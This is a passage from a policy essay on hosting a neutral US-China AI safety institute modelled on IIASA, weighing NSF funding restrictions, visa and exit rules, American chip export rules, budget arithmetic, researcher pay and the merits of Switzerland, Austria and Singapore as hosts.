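The American government mainly restricts money. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would stop funding work with organisations on twelve government lists. Senior researchers on an NSF grant would not be allowed to hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its research funding, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) notes that the lists include Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged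 Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the ban also covers the listed organisations' employees, and that the NSF had previously considered such projects case by case.

The NSF planned to start restricting collaborations with listed foreign organisations on 1 October. An American scientist with an NSF grant would have to obey the policy even when working in Geneva. The policy could also affect the institute's income. The NSF is taking over the American membership of IIASA, so it would be an obvious agency to pay American dues to an AI institute. But it would not fund any organisation for the purpose of research with a listed body, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*. The institute could still recruit from Chinese organisations that are not on the lists.

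A third country could help more with visas, since neither US nor Chinese visa rules would apply at an institute in Vienna. A week after the NSF's announcement, the US government shortened the stays it allows foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists, ending a policy from 1978 (China Daily, *White House tightens rules for visa holders*, 2026). Student visas will last four years at most. Beijing may respond in kind, according to Chen's *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (2026).

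But a host country controls only its own borders and courts. It could give the institute's staff immunity in those courts, but that would not protect them when they went home. China's new regulations also allow the authorities to bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years after they return, if they have broken the law abroad in a way that harms national security. Before explaining a training method to an American colleague, a Chinese researcher would have to consider how an official might later describe the conversation. IIASA's Soviet researchers had less to fear from discussing their work on forests or rivers.

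### Chips under American control

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and American export rules still apply after a sale. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes it as a way to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo (the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations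 a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The rule counts linked data centres together and still applies if a chip's use changes after delivery. An institute could therefore buy its chips legally, then need a licence two years later because it had started serving Chinese companies.

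The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so an institute in Geneva could apparently employ Chinese scientists without triggering it. If the institute let Alibaba's engineers log in to its computers from Hangzhou, their use would count towards the threshold. A researcher on loan from Alibaba is a harder case, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

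Other American rules depend on nationality. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, wherever the release happens, but they exempt published research. The November rule abolished the separate export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. An institute might still be unable to get the newest weights, since the government still limits Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

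IIASA managed without the exemption from the American computer embargo that the Soviets had hinted at in 1970. Its data links let researchers use computers that could not have been shipped to them. The November rule is aimed at the modern version of this remote access, so an AI institute could not rely on such access for large amounts of computing.

A narrow exemption might have a better chance than the broad one the Soviets wanted. For example, the American government could license a fixed number of chips at one address, only for work on models that anyone can download, and inspect the records of what the chips ran. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also spoken for the American side on the AI dialogue with China, so he could at least raise both subjects in the same meeting.

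### What IIASA's first budget would buy

IIASA's negotiators planned for a budget of $3 million a year. American consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1972, so this would be about $24 million today. To see what that would buy, suppose the host provides the building and each researcher costs $250,000 a year, including a salary of about $150,000, insurance, travel and a share of the support staff. Suppose also that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or about $21,900 a year running continuously. Chip rents in particular change quickly.

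| Share of budget spent on people | Researchers | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72 | about 270 |
| 50% | 48 | about 550 |
| 25% | 24 | about 820 |

An even split would pay for about as many researchers as IIASA had staff of all kinds in 1974. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, the 550 chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The institute could therefore test and modify open-weight models, but it could not train anything close to a frontier model.

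It would also stay below the November threshold, even if Chinese companies used all its chips. The margin is fairly thin, since the same money would rent about 760 chips at $1.80 an hour. If the institute rented space in a commercial data centre, the centre's other Chinese customers would also count towards the threshold. Still, the rule is a much smaller obstacle to an institute of this size than to one that wanted to build its own frontier models.

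### Pay and secondments

The assumed salary of $150,000 is low for this field. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs at roughly $300,000 to $550,000 a year, not counting shares, and Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, was offering about £65,000 to £145,000. If competing with companies raised the neutral institute's cost per researcher to $600,000, half of its budget would pay for 20 people instead of 48.

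IIASA could not match American salaries either. Raiffa and his successor looked for scientists who were due a sabbatical. McDonald writes that IIASA's main attraction was the promise of interesting research, and that some people also liked the idea of helping to save the planet. An AI safety institute could recruit in the same way, because many people in the field say they chose it for moral reasons. But the most interesting models are inside the companies, so the institute's research would be less of an attraction than IIASA's was.

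Fixed terms would help, since researchers are more likely to accept a pay cut for a year than for a career. Companies could also second employees and keep paying them, much as the US National Academy of Sciences topped up the salaries of some Americans at IIASA. A secondment would cost the institute little, but the researcher would still have to keep the employer's secrets and might worry about reaching conclusions the employer wouldn't like. Secondments from Chinese companies would also raise the question of whether the institute's computing was "for" those companies.

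A one-year term is probably the best compromise for researchers. After two years away from a leading AI company, a researcher might come back out of date. Six-month terms would avoid this but leave little time for joint work. They would also bring more new arrivals from China, each of whom might need an exit permit.

### Switzerland, Austria and Singapore

The three most plausible hosts have different weaknesses.

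| | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by both powers | Good; neutral and outside the EU | Good; both already belong to IIASA | Very good for meetings; less certain for a laboratory |
| Legal privileges | Long experience with international bodies | Precedent for a nongovernmental institute | Can grant them by law |
| Research base | Strongest, with a large public supercomputer | Smaller | Strong, with its own AI safety institute |
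| Exposure to pressure | American tariffs | EU sanctions and export rules | American chip licences |

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, who co-wrote the 2019 plan for a Swiss hub, considers Switzerland a credible host partly because the United Nations has its European headquarters there, according to Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*. In early 2023 she also said that American chip controls were a sign of how difficult cooperation on AI had become. The same article describes Lab42, a private laboratory in Davos with about a dozen researchers. Its supporters call it politically neutral, but they want it to help Europe compete with China and the United States, so its neutrality would not attract either country.

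State secretary Bernard Maissen explains in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) that the Swiss government plans to host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The country's two federal technology institutes have built an open language model on the national supercomputer, Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The government could lend an institute 550 of them, about a twentieth of the machine, much as Austria lent a palace. That would free half of the $24 million for researchers. But Switzerland is vulnerable to foreign pressure. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and the Swiss took three months to negotiate it down to 15 per cent.

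Austria gave IIASA its privileges without a treaty, which would be a useful precedent if the American government did not want to sign a treaty with China. IIASA's staff know how to run a place where rivals work together, and anyone studying verification would benefit from being near the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. But Austria joined the EU in 1995, so it has to apply European sanctions and export controls even if they harm the institute.

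Singapore may be the easiest place for Chinese and American AI researchers to meet, as the two consensus conferences showed. Both powers are looking for AI partners in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). But the November rule introduced licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, because American officials fear that chips sent there end up in China. Companies based in the United States can qualify for an exception, but a neutral institute could not. Beijing also has reason to be cautious, because Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

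Switzerland looks like the best place for a laboratory, mainly because it could supply computing power as well as a building. Singapore is a better place for meetings, which don't need computing power.

### Neutral ground and American chips

A sceptic could object that none of these countries would really be neutral, because the American government would control the chips wherever the institute was. It can also change its policy, and the three possible hosts had no vote in its recent changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, including all three countries. The Trump administration said that May it would not enforce the rule, then formally withdrew most of it eighteen months later while adding the new limits.

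The institute could not easily balance American chips with Chinese ones. In May 2025 the American government warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips might break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. If China contributed as much hardware as the United States, just as the Soviet Union had paid equal dues, its contribution might therefore need the American government's approval.

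IIASA also depended on the American government, but it managed for seven years without its support. The other members could replace some of the missing money, but Austria or Switzerland could not replace missing Nvidia chips. Dependence on American chips is therefore a strong objection to an institute that needs thousands of the newest ones. It is a weaker objection to one that needs a few hundred older chips, because the institute could keep using those it already had if the American government stopped new deliveries.

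China would have similar power over the institute because it could call its researchers home or refuse to let them leave the country. Each government could therefore stop joint work on its own, much as each bloc could block a decision in IIASA's Council. A government that did so would also lose the institute's work for itself, but this would deter it only if it valued that work.
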